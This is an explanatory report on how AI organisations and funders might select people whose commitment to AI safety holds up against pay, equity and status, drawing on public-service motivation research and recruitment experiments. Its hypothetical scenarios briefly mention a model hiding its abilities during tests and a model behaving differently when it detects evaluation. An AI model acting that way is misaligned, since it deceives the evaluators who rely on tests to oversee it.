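# Selecting people whose commitment to AI safety survives pay, equity and status

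## What safety commitment is, and what it would mean for it to survive incentives

Selecting for safety commitment means trying to pick people who will put safety first even when they lose money or standing by doing so. AI companies do this, as do the foundations and donors that fund AI safety work. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Much of it depends on decisions made inside frontier companies, which build the most capable models. People there decide whether to report a worrying test result, delay a release, or back a colleague who wants to stop a training run. Outsiders seldom see these decisions, and the people who make them often own shares in the company.

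Part of the difficulty is timing. An employer chooses a person from a CV and some interviews, but the decision that tests their commitment may come four or five years later, when they may be rich on paper and the safe choice would reduce the value of their shares. A funder that pays for a young researcher's training takes a similar risk, since the researcher may later move to a far better paid job at a frontier company.

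Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raises the problem with applicants directly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a culture interview that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could hurt revenue. A candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had said they would not be happy if the stock fell to zero, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source familiar with the matter. The company has been preparing a stock-market listing, which Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*,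 expected to enrich its more than 2,500 employees.

That answer is hard to interpret because it describes a feeling, and the company needs to know how the person would act. Someone can be miserable about losing a fortune and still vote to give it up, while someone else can say cheerfully that the money does not matter and then fight the decision when it arrives.

### Four things that look alike

Safety commitment is a disposition to make personal sacrifices to reduce serious risks from AI, shown in conduct and not only in stated views. It is durable if it still governs conduct years later, when acting against it would bring more pay, shares or status. Three other traits are easily mistaken for safety commitment.

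One trait is caring about AI risk, meaning being worried or moved by it. Another is believing certain forecasts, such as that catastrophe is likely or that it could come within ten years. A person can believe these and feel little, or see a business opportunity in them. A third is loyalty to an employer's mission, which attaches to one organisation's plan for dealing with the risk. *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation* (Kjeldsen, 2012) summarises a relevant distinction by the economist Julian Le Grand. Some altruists want people in need to get help no matter who gives it, while others want to be the ones who give it. An employee of the second sort may find it very hard to support a delay that hands the work to a competitor, even one who would do it just as safely.

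Suppose an engineer spends her weekends reading research on how to keep AI under human control. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime at one in ten, and she thinks her employer is the most careful AI company. Four years after she joined, her shares are worth $6 million and she will soon be free to sell them. A safety team finds signs that a new model hides its abilities during tests, and asks colleagues to sign a memo calling for a six-month delay. She thinks the team is right, but she does not sign, and tells herself that enough other people will. Her worry is sincere, her estimate of the risk has not changed and she would defend the company to anyone, but she is unwilling to risk the money for the sake of safety.

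Surveys of public servants have found a similar gap between caring about a cause and making sacrifices for it. The closest well-studied concept to safety commitment is public service motivation (PSM), a drive to serve the public interest that researchers measure with surveys. James Perry and Lois Wise introduced the idea in 1990 as a predisposition to respond to "motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions and organizations". Later scholars tied it less closely to government. A 1999 definition that Kjeldsen quotes covers altruistic service to a community, a state, a nation or humanity, which would include such service by people at a private AI company.

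The survey scales consist of statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *Investigating the Structure and Meaning of Public Service Motivation across Populations*, Kim, Vandenabeele and colleagues tested candidate statements on 2,868 local government employees in 12 countries and kept 16, four for each of four dimensions: attraction to public service, commitment to public values, compassion and self-sacrifice. Respondents agreed less with statements that involved personal loss. "To act ethically is essential for public servants" averaged 4.41, while "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society" averaged 3.02, about the midpoint of the scale. Commitment to public values correlated at 0.85 with attraction to public service but at only 0.48 with self-sacrifice. An employer who hired on the total score would therefore be combining twelve statements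 about caring with only four about sacrifice, and people can agree with any of the sixteen without giving anything up. Kim and colleagues also warn that the statements carry somewhat different meanings in different countries, so scores from different workforces may not be directly comparable.

Intrinsic motivation is a broader idea. It means wanting to do work for its own sake or for the good it does, rather than for a separate reward. Many psychologists use the term only for enjoyment of the activity itself, so Kjeldsen does not treat PSM, which aims to benefit other people, as purely intrinsic. The distinction matters in an AI laboratory because a researcher who loves working out how to make models more capable has strong intrinsic motivation in the narrow sense, which may make a pause harder to accept. Economists and psychologists use "crowding out" to mean that a reward, such as a bonus,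 weakens intrinsic motivation that was already there.

### How an organisation ends up with the people it has

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes mostly from the people in it, and that a repeating cycle determines who those people are. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise the cycle as attraction, selection and attrition. People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations choose applicants who resemble their current members, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider predicted that the staff would grow more alike in personality and interests over the years.

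This report uses a separate term for each step of Schneider's model. Self-selection is people sorting themselves into or out of a job by deciding whether to apply, accept or stay. Screening is the employer's or funder's attempt to tell applicants apart. Attrition is people leaving. Researchers who study PSM add socialization, a change in a person's values caused by working in an organisation, which Schneider's three steps omit. *Public service motivation and sectoral employment in Russia*, by Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, describes a long dispute over whether government employees score higher on PSM because people with high PSM seek out government jobs or because the jobs raise their PSM. Only panel studies, which follow the same people from university into work, can begin to settle this question.

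Any of these processes could explain why a company's staff all profess concern about safety. If the cause was self-selection, a large pay rise might change who applies. If it was socialization, the concern may last only as long as the environment in which staff learned it.

Schneider's cycle doesn't favour safety either, because it makes people more alike around whatever the organisation actually rewards. If a company rewards shipping products day to day, the people who leave because they don't fit may be the ones its interviewers picked for their caution. The company can screen well when hiring and still have few of these people left after five years.

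The model describes possibilities better than it predicts outcomes. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an experiment in which subjects with job offers from two organisations accepted one. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the people who chose each organisation, which is weak support for the idea that like attracts like. An AI company cannot assume that its mission statement will attract only applicants who share the mission.

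### Why conduct under cost is the test

People's accounts of what they would give up are poor evidence of what they do give up. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers £20 each, which they could spend, up to £1 in each of 20 rounds, to soften or stop electric shocks to a person they had just met. Whatever they kept could grow as much as tenfold. The shocks they watched on video were recordings. Another 26 volunteers only read a description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while the volunteers with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of those who read the description said they would keep anything at the other person's expense, but all 20 volunteers with real money did. In the team's separate survey of 88 people, 74% expected the real version to bring out more kindness than the imagined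 one.

The groups were small, and the readers gave one overall answer while the others made twenty choices, so part of the gap may come from the format. In a second study, the researchers gradually added detail to the imagined version, and answers moved closer to real behaviour. A precise interview question should therefore predict behaviour better than a vague one. But the error is still awkward for an employer, because people looked more generous in their answers than they were in practice.

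A candidate can sincerely say what they would do if the stock fell to zero and still be wrong. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a paper on moral dilemmas, connects this kind of error to what psychologists call the hot/cold empathy gap, in which people who consider a situation calmly mispredict how they will choose once they are in it and feel its pull.

Some people do distort their answers. *Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation* (Kim and Kim, 2016) found that ordinary surveys of public service motivation, with no job at stake, draw inflated answers. The study used a list experiment in Korea, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can trace an answer to a particular statement.

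Whether PSM scores correlate with helpful behaviour depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. Awan, Esteve and van Witteloostuijn (2020), in *Talking the talk, but not walking the walk*, found that the compassion part of PSM correlated with people's own reports of helping, but not with helping that the researchers observed. However, in *Prosocial Behavior and Public Service Motivation*, Esteve, Urbig and colleagues had 263 students play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot, and students with higher PSM cooperated more. So the scores probably carry some information, but the stakes in both studies were far lower than those a shareholder faces when deciding whether to back a delay.

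This is why conduct matters. The useful evidence is a costly signal, meaning evidence of a trait that is much harder to produce for someone who lacks the trait. Turning down a large sum to keep a promise qualifies, but an eloquent answer about values does not, especially when candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, as Axios reported. The sacrifice also has to be real. Anthropic refused a deal that would have given the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and lost government contracts. But Axios noted that the Claude app then rose to first place in the US app-store charts, so it is unclear whether the refusal cost the company anything on balance. The same doubt applies to an employee who speaks up for safety in a team that admires it, because that employee has not yet given anything up.

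### Drift and changes of mind

Value drift is the loss of an earlier moral commitment over time. The term is often used in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, many of whom have gone into AI safety. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, a post on the movement's forum, defines drift as becoming less motivated to do altruistic things and distinguishes this from switching causes or methods. *Value drift*, a short reference entry, notes that values can also change for the better as people grow wiser.

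So a changed view alone does not show that someone's commitment has drifted. Suppose two friends both gave up good salaries to work at a safety charity. One now joins a frontier company because she has come to think that the important safety decisions are made inside. The other had already moved to that company, and he resigns because he now thinks his work there speeds up a dangerous race. Both can be fully committed, even though they cannot both be right about strategy. Drift would be a fall in what they are willing to give up for safety anywhere, by any method.

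The man's resignation is stronger evidence of commitment than the woman's new job, though. Employees at such companies receive equity (shares or rights to shares), which they usually earn, or vest, over several years. By resigning, the man gives up his unvested shares, which is a costly signal. The woman gets a raise when she joins. She may be just as committed, but her move fits self-interest equally well, and observers will learn which motivated her only when the two conflict.

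She may not know the answer herself. Motivated reasoning is reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests while believing one has judged fairly, and it feels just like changing one's mind for good reasons. If she found an argument for joining weak for years and then persuasive in the month of the offer, it is worth re-examining. Her decision is also worth re-examining if she can't name anything the company could do that would make her leave.

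*Against value drift*, from the same community, makes the sharper objection that people respond largely to incentives, including selfish ones such as reputation, prizes and belonging, and that those who fall away do so because their incentives changed, not their values. This is probably overstated, since some people do keep their commitments without support from others. But if it is even partly right, selection is harder. A candidate who spent ten years donating and working on safety among friends who honoured both was, in part, rewarded for it, so that record is weaker evidence of how they will act once an employer changes the rewards.

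### What "reliably" could mean

The weakest useful standard for a screen is that it does better than chance. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 applicants have durable commitment, so the base rate (the share of applicants who have the trait before any screening) is 20%. The screen passes 60% of those 200 and 35% of the other 800, which lets through 120 committed people and 280 others and raises the committed share to 30%. The screen's validity, the correlation between a selection test's score and the later conduct it is meant to predict, is about 0.2. That is a gain for a company hiring hundreds of people, but most of the new staff would still lack the trait.

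A second standard is being good enough for a few key posts, such as seats on a committee that can stop a release. An employer can spend months on each of these appointments and insist on a long record of choices that involved personal sacrifice. Commitment also matters more in these posts. If five members decide by majority and each has a 30% chance of holding firm, the chance that at least three do so is about 16%. If each member's chance is 80%, it rises to 94%. These figures assume that members fail independently, which is optimistic when all five hold the same shares and answer to the same chief executive. If all five always hold firm or give in together, the second figure falls to 80%, the same as for a single member.

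The most demanding standard is that selection works well enough to replace other safeguards, such as outside audits, legal duties to report dangers, protection for whistleblowers and a regulator's power to halt training. Selection would then have to work for everyone who could do grave harm by failing once. Suppose that 50 employees could each hide a dangerous test result alone, and that each has a 99% chance of not doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them hides one is about 61%.

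## How mission and pay shape who applies

What a job offers determines who applies, before the employer can screen anyone. If a job appealed only to people who cared about its purpose, the employer would have much less selecting to do. Economists have studied this possibility mostly in public services and charities, where managers have long worried that better pay attracts the wrong people.

### Why a shared mission can replace some pay

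The standard model comes from Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). An employer wants a project to succeed but cannot see how hard the worker tries, so it can reward only the result. The worker chooses how much effort to make, which sets the chance of success, and each extra bit of effort is more unpleasant than the last. Someone who cares only about money stops when the unpleasantness of more effort would outweigh the increase in their expected bonus. Someone who shares the employer's mission also gains when the project succeeds, which raises their effort exactly as a larger bonus would. Effort equals b + θ, where b is the bonus and θ is the value the worker places on success for its own sake.

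If a worker has no good alternative and values success at θ, an employer that values it at π does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2. It should pay no bonus if the worker values success at least as much as it does. Suppose success is worth $60,000 to the employer, and a worker's effort raises the chance of success by one percentage point for every $1,000 that success is worth to them, including the bonus. For a worker who cares only about money, the best bonus is $30,000, and the chance of success is 30%. For a worker who also values success itself at $20,000, the best bonus falls to $20,000, but the worker puts in more effort and the chance of success rises to 40%.

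Competition for staff reduces the saving. When other employers bid for the worker, the bonus has to match what they would pay, minus the value the worker places on the mission. Besley and Ghatak note that American for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit ones do. As market competition grew, non-profit hospitals also tied managers' pay more closely to economic results. So an AI company that pays very well may still have sincere staff, because its competitors' offers push up what it has to pay.

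The model gives little guidance on selection because it assumes that employers can see perfectly who shares their mission. An employer that has already found motivated people can pay them low bonuses, but the model doesn't imply that cutting bonuses would help find them.

The model's workers also get their reward when the project succeeds. At an AI company the project might be the next AI system, and staff who believe in it would work hard on it and be disappointed by a halt. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching people to a mission makes an organisation conservative and makes it harder to change course. Staff who joined for the sake of safety could protect it by resisting executives who tried to abandon it, but staff who joined to build powerful AI could equally resist a pause.

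### Why a talented applicant for a modest job probably cares

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) make the more realistic assumption that employers see applicants' traits only imperfectly. They ask who will apply for a job that helps others but pays modestly. They use "prosociality" to mean how far a person shares in the benefits that their work brings to others.

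Leaving aside the effort of applying and the risk of rejection, a person who could earn $350 a month elsewhere will take a rural health job that pays $300 if helping patients is worth at least $50 a month to them. A person who could earn $1,000 will take it only if helping is worth at least $700. Talent raises earnings elsewhere more than it raises them in this job, so the most talented applicants have to be highly prosocial. This holds even if talent and prosociality are unrelated in the population.

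If the job also offers career prospects worth $200 a month, the person who could earn $350 elsewhere no longer needs to care about patients at all, and the one who could earn $1,000 needs to value helping them at only $500. So at each level of talent, the job now attracts people who care less about helping than earlier applicants had to. But it also attracts more talented people. If nobody values helping at more than $700, the most talented applicant used to be someone who could earn $1,000 elsewhere and is now someone who could earn $1,200, and both value helping at $700.

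An employer that picked at random from the new pool might therefore hire less prosocial people than before, while one that picked the most talented applicants would hire more capable people who were just as prosocial.

### The Zambian recruitment experiment

Ashraf and colleagues tested this in 2010, when Zambia's government was creating a civil-service post called the community health assistant. The new staff would visit households in remote areas. Until then, charities and religious groups had organised this work, often with volunteers. The government wanted two assistants for each of 167 communities.

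The researchers randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, recruitment posters described the job as a chance to serve the community by preventing illness among family and neighbours. In the other, the posters presented it as a step towards better-paid posts such as nurse or clinical officer. The entry requirements were the same and neither poster mentioned pay.

After hiring, everyone trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. This let the researchers separate the effect of attracting different people from the effect of offering them different rewards. As a check, they asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards naming benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16.4% of their beans on a good future career, compared with 11.9% for recruits from the community districts. Nearly two years later, the shares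 were 16.0% and 15.1%.

The researchers measured talent by school-leaving exam scores and the number of science exams passed. They measured prosociality by combining two answers, neither of which required applicants to give anything up. Applicants said whether they expected to be living in the community in five to ten years, and chose among pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees.

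Among the 1,585 people who came to interviews, those from the career districts had higher exam scores on average (24.8 against 23.3). They were also less prosocial on average (2.34 against 2.51), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). The prosociality gap appeared only among applicants with weaker exam results, as the theory predicts, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero at any exam score.

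Local panels of five then chose whom to hire. An applicant with no special strengths had about a 9% chance of selection. Being among the top three in exam scores added 15 to 19 percentage points, and wanting a higher-ranked health job added 6 to 11. Being among the top three in prosociality added only 3 to 7, and in the career districts the researchers could not distinguish its effect from zero. Even so, the people hired in the two sets of districts had the same average prosociality, 2.55.

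The panels mostly chose on talent, and self-selection had already made the talented applicants in both groups equally prosocial. The panels could therefore have picked equally prosocial recruits without spotting the careerists, so the experiment gives little reason to think that interviewers can detect prosociality. An AI company that copied the panels' method would get the same benefit only if talent and commitment went together among its own applicants.

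The recruits from the career districts did better work. Over 18 months, they each made 29% more household visits than the other recruits (94 more, against an average of 319). They organised about twice as many community meetings, and births at health centres in their areas rose by 30%. The share of young children who were underweight was 21% in the community districts and about 5 percentage points (25%) lower in the career districts. This estimate is less certain than the one for visits, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.11 depending on the method. Recruits in both groups were equally likely to have stayed.

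The finding is encouraging about ambition in AI safety, since health workers who came for a career served their patients at least as well as those who came to help. But the study measured how much work they did, and as far as the data show, none of them had to choose between a promotion and a patient's interests. The traits that best predicted performance explained only 44% of the gap between the groups, so much of the career recruits' advantage came from something the study did not measure.

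### Why other studies disagree

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports a recruitment drive in which Mexico's government sought 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month at 65 of the 106 recruitment sites, chosen at random, and 3,750 at the rest. The 2,254 people who came for screening took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and public service motivation.

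At the higher wage, applicants had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored better on the reasoning test. J-PAL's summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, reports that they also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation (PSM). The difference is small, but critics of high pay would expect a lower score. Dal Bó and colleagues found no effect of the higher wage on their measures of integrity.

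In one theory, a higher wage lowers the average motivation of applicants if motivation is unrelated to earning power in the population. If people who can earn more also tend to be more motivated, and the link is strong enough, a higher wage raises both the average earning power and the average motivation of applicants.

Applicants in the Mexican study described their own motives while competing for a job, which weakens the evidence. The Korean list experiment found that people overstate their public service motivation even in anonymous surveys, and abler applicants may be better at guessing which answers an employer wants. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that serious misreporting was unlikely, because applicants signed an honour code and their answers fitted together as honest answers would. The study also ended at recruitment, so it did not test whether applicants with higher motivation scores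 served the public better.

Most applicants in Mexico also had little to give up. Only 14% had a job when they applied, and even the lower wage was more than about 65% of local people earned. Many people who cared nothing for public service would have been better off taking the job at either wage.

In Uganda, higher advertised earnings put off some of the people the employer most wanted. Deserranno (2019, *Financial Incentives as Signals*) worked with BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation recruiting village health promoters. The promoters gave health advice, checked on pregnant women and new mothers, and earned money by selling soap, medicines and household goods. Their incomes varied widely. Some groups of women saw a leaflet saying a promoter could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month, about $59. Others saw "up to 30,000" or "at least 7,000".

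J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised earnings attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health before were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. A separate experiment suggests this was because women knew little about the job and treated the pay as a clue to its purpose. Among women who saw the lowest figure, 40.3% thought the job put private goals and earning money ahead of social ones, and the highest figure raised that share by 6.9 percentage points.

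Promoters recruited with the highest figure were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, and they carried out fewer of the health checks. Part of this may be disappointment, since a woman who joined expecting $59 a month and earned much less had a reason to leave whatever her motives. Ashraf and colleagues cite the result as an example of people dropping out after earning less than they expected. The fall in applications from past volunteers is better evidence about selection, because they decided whether to apply before they had earned anything.

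British data partly match the findings from Uganda. *Crowding Out Intrinsic Motivation in the Public Sector* (Georgellis, Iossa and Tabvuma, 2011) followed British workers over several years and found that the work itself drew people into public jobs more than the pay did. Higher pay made intrinsically motivated people less likely to join universities and the National Health Service, but the study did not find this effect in the rest of the public sector. Pay was not assigned at random, so other differences between the jobs may explain part of the pattern.

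Countries differ most clearly in whether public service attracts honest people. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang paid Indian students according to their self-reported dice rolls, so that improbably high totals revealed cheating. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort and colleagues found that in Denmark the more honest students preferred public service. Dishonest students cared more about money and leaned towards the better-paid private sector. Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates.

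Much of the disagreement can be explained by where a person who mainly wants money would choose to work. In Denmark that person does better in business, while in India a government post can offer security, good pay for someone without exceptional skills, and sometimes bribes. Public service attracted people who liked what it offered compared with their alternatives, and had no inherent appeal to either honest or dishonest people. An AI company with a safety mission should expect the same, and should ask what a capable person who cares nothing for safety would think of its job offer.

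How much applicants already know also matters. The Ugandan women inferred the job's purpose from a leaflet, whereas in Zambia it was obvious that a community health post was meant to help people. Researchers also measured different things, from past volunteering to honesty in a dice game, and these need not be correlated. *Intrinsic Motivation, Effort and the Call to Public Service*, a study of Indonesian students, reduces this problem by using a measure of motivation that exactly matches the task's mission. No experiment has yet done this for AI safety, where generosity to the poor may not predict any interest in slowing down a model release.

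### Low pay as a filter

If a modest salary deters people who mainly want money, an employer might keep pay low on purpose. Some policymakers have argued for this in health and education, and it has obvious appeal for safety charities, which often can't afford high salaries anyway.

A low salary is easier for some people to accept than for others. Suppose two equally able researchers could each earn $400,000 at a frontier company, and a safety charity offers them $90,000. One has family money and owns her home, while the other has large student debts and supports his parents. She may accept out of mild curiosity, and he may have to decline even though he cares far more about the work. The charity would then have selected for wealth while believing it had selected for commitment. People with children and people from poorer countries and families would be more likely to drop out, and the remaining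 staff might share the same blind spots.

Low pay also fails to screen out people with poor alternatives. A salary of $90,000 is no sacrifice for someone whose next-best offer is $80,000. Nor does low pay screen out people who take the job to advance their careers. Ashraf and colleagues note that interns typically accept low pay for the sake of a later career. A year at a safety charity on a small stipend may be a sacrifice, or it may be the easiest way to get a job at a frontier company. Low pay is a good test of commitment only if it lasts longer than an ambitious person would be willing to wait.

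Low pay can raise the share of applicants who are committed, but it also shrinks the pool, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 people who might apply for 150 posts, 200 have durable commitment. At a low salary, only half of the committed people can afford to apply, and 10% of the others apply because they want the job for some other reason. The employer gets 180 applicants, of whom 100, or 56%, are committed, up from 20% of the original group. That is a bigger improvement than many interviews could achieve. But the employer has lost 100 committed people and can reject only 30 applicants, so it has to hire almost regardless of skill.

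Safety work requires skill as well as commitment, because a devoted but mediocre evaluator may miss signs that a model is hiding its abilities. J-PAL reports that the lower wage in the Mexican experiment attracted applicants with less work experience and lower reasoning scores, and that about 43% of the people to whom the government offered a job at that wage accepted, compared with 58% at the higher wage. In Zambia, the poster that appealed only to service attracted a less able group, whose communities ended up with more underweight children.

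A moderate salary is probably a better filter than a very low one because it doesn't exclude people simply for having bills to pay. If the charity paid $180,000, the researcher with debts could accept, and both researchers would still give up more than half of what they could earn. The employer would still lose some talented people and learn less about the commitment of rich applicants than of poor ones.

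An employer can also change what it advertises without changing what it pays. After the Ugandan study, BRAC began to describe the promoter's role more as volunteering and to play down the earnings, according to J-PAL. An AI company could tell applicants at the start that it may halt a profitable project, and that this could wipe out most of the value of their shares. The warning might discourage a few people who would hate working under those conditions. It will have less effect than the Ugandan leaflets did, because the women who read them had little other information, while anyone who applies to a leading AI company can look up what its employees earn.

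### When the mission job is also among the best paid

Ashraf and colleagues would expect their Zambian result to hold elsewhere under three conditions. The work must have a social benefit that everyone knows about. Recruiters must be able to recognise ability. And the job must reward ability less than work elsewhere does, because otherwise every able person would apply, however little they cared about others.

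A frontier AI company may well meet the first two conditions. Its stated mission is well known, although people disagree about whether its work serves that mission, and it can test applicants' technical skill directly. It fails the third condition for most of the people it hires. Few employers pay a talented machine-learning researcher more, and shares in a successful company can be worth many times the salary, so applying serves the researcher's self-interest as well as their ideals. In Zambia, hiring health workers on talent also brought in prosocial people, but at such a company it would bring in talented people with an ordinary mixture of motives.

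High pay can cause this problem even when it attracts more committed applicants. In the example with 1,000 possible applicants, suppose the employer now pays as well as anyone. Of the 200 committed people, 180 apply, since they can afford to. So do 600 of the other 800. The employer has almost twice as many committed applicants as it had at the low salary, but they make up only 23% of the pool, barely above their 20% share of all possible applicants. Even a screen as accurate as the one in the previous section's example would raise that share only to 34%. The employer therefore has to rely almost entirely on interviews and reference checks to identify the committed applicants.

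Some committed people will stay away at any salary because they think frontier companies are speeding up a dangerous race, so a frontier company's applicant pool over-represents people who already believe its strategy is sound. As in Uganda, very high pay may add to this effect if outsiders take it as a sign that the company has become an ordinary business.

When someone joined a company is some evidence of their motives. A person who left a secure, well-paid job for a new company with an uncertain future and a strong safety mission took a real risk, although a gambler who hoped for valuable shares might have done the same. A person who joins the same company shortly before a stock-market listing takes much less risk, so the decision reveals less about them. Anthropic's chief executive has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and this gives him grounds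 to ask even if they are just as sincere as the earlier ones.

If two rich companies offer a candidate the same package and she picks the one with the better safety record, she shows a preference but gives up no money for it. If she turns down an extra $500,000 a year to work there, she gives up money that someone unconcerned with safety would probably have taken. Even then, she might simply expect that company's shares to rise faster.

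## What interviews, tests and past conduct reveal about candidates

A company that pays as well as anyone attracts applicants with many different motives, so it has to identify the committed ones through interviews, tests and checks on their past conduct. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well these tools predict job performance. They know much less about whether the tools predict who will give up money or status on principle, and nobody appears to have tested this for AI safety.

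### What AI organisations do now

In its culture interview, Anthropic asks candidates to describe a moral quandary and how they handled it, in addition to the question about the stock falling to zero. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests questions to its interviewers without fully scripting them, which could explain why candidates remember different versions of the stock question. Two former employees said the company added the stock question to an existing interview, and posts on Blind show candidates answering it in 2025. The Washington Post found that Anthropic used the interview even for back-office and policy jobs, in reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

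Applicants prepare heavily for the interviews. Bloomberg put average spending on private coaching at $4,600. That is less than 2% of a year's base pay for a staff software engineer at the company, which Fore gives as $320,000 to $405,000 before any shares. Exponent, a coaching firm, says in its *Anthropic culture guide* that interviewers may spend several minutes on follow-up questions about a single answer, and that a strong candidate admits mistakes and habitually considers downstream risks. This advice is as useful to someone who wants to pass as cautious as it is to a cautious person who interviews badly.

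Candidates can get much of this help free from the employers. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages applicants to practise their answers with Claude and suggests asking it for a study guide that covers AI safety concepts. The company forbids applicants to invent experiences and allows AI in live interviews only when it says so. OpenAI (2025) tells applicants to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?" and to rehearse likely questions aloud with ChatGPT. Its recruiters also promised advice on "demonstrating alignment with OpenAI's mission" at an event for job-seekers, *Careers at The Frontier*.

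OpenAI's formal process resembles that of other technology companies. According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, candidates take skills tests and then spend four to six hours with four to six interviewers. The company looks for "alignment with our mission and values" and may ask for references at the end. Google DeepMind says it assesses everyone on clearly defined criteria and advises candidates to think about how its mission resonates with them personally. Employees who refer a friend or former colleague must be able to vouch for both their work and their alignment with the mission.

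Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wants "mission-first owners", according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Technical candidates go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* also lists a criminal record check, baseline security clearance and a search of a register of civil servants who were dismissed for fraud, or would have been had they not resigned first. People on that register cannot work in the civil service for five years.

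All four organisations say they care about mission, but none tells applicants that it will look for evidence of a past sacrifice.

### What an interview can predict

Structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against written criteria, while in an unstructured one the interviewer follows the conversation and forms an impression. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* reports validities of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, citing a 2022 review by the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues.

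An employer sees the later job performance only of the people it hired, most of whom scored well on its tests. Because their scores are so similar, a test seems to predict performance less well among them than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust the estimate upwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier reviews applied this adjustment wrongly and that the corrected estimates are often quite different. Cognitive ability tests no longer rank first. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor.

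Even the strongest predictor is fairly weak. If interview scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a validity of 0.42 means someone with an above-average interview score has about a 64% chance of performing above average. At a validity of 0.19 the chance is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Those figures also concern the wrong outcome. Studies of hiring mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor might well give a lower rating to an engineer who delayed a release over a worrying test result. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* argues that a tool's validity depends heavily on how closely it matches the outcome it is meant to predict. Discussing debugging in an interview resembles the job, but answering questions about giving up a fortune doesn't much resemble doing it. An AI company therefore has no reason to expect a validity of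 0.42 from its culture interview, even if it scripts every question.

Anthropic's stock question is situational because it asks about an imagined future. Employers also use written versions, in which candidates choose among possible responses to a scenario. Sackett's 2022 review estimated the validity of these written versions for predicting job performance at about 0.26. Candidates who fake an answer usually work out what the employer hopes to hear, which is easy when Anthropic is asking about safety and money. Honest candidates may still overestimate themselves, as FeldmanHall and colleagues' electric-shock experiment suggests, though probably less when the imagined situation is detailed.

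An interviewer would learn more by describing a specific situation than by asking "How would you feel?" Suppose the candidate can sell their shares in three weeks. A colleague has found that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the candidate's manager thinks the finding is noise, and the candidate must sign the release form by five o'clock. What do they do first, and whom do they tell? Interviewers could agree beforehand to score an answer well if the candidate names a step they would lose something by taking, and badly if every step passes the problem to someone else. A coached candidate could still prepare for this, but would have to prepare for many such cases.

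Answers to the moral-quandary question are easier to check because they concern something that has already happened. When candidates describe a time they suffered for doing what they thought was right, the interviewer can ask about dates, sums of money and who else was there. A liar has to invent consistent details, and the interviewer can ring one of the people named. Without that phone call, the question mainly tests storytelling. It may also favour people whose dilemmas make good anecdotes over those who quietly did the right thing and thought little of it.

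Anthropic says it uses Claude to transcribe interviews, so it may have the data for a study comparing what people said when they applied with what they did several years later. No AI company appears to have published such a study.

### Integrity tests and personality questionnaires

Shops, banks and warehouses have long used integrity tests to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct. Some tests use direct questions about attitudes to stealing and past wrongdoing, while others use personality questions to assess dishonesty indirectly. They are the closest thing to a commercial test of character, and researchers have debated them for more than thirty years.

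*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, published in 1993, combined 665 estimates covering more than half a million data points and found a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, published nearly two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues found a much lower validity for predicting job performance. Studies whose authors worked for test publishers averaged 0.27, compared with 0.12 for studies by other researchers.

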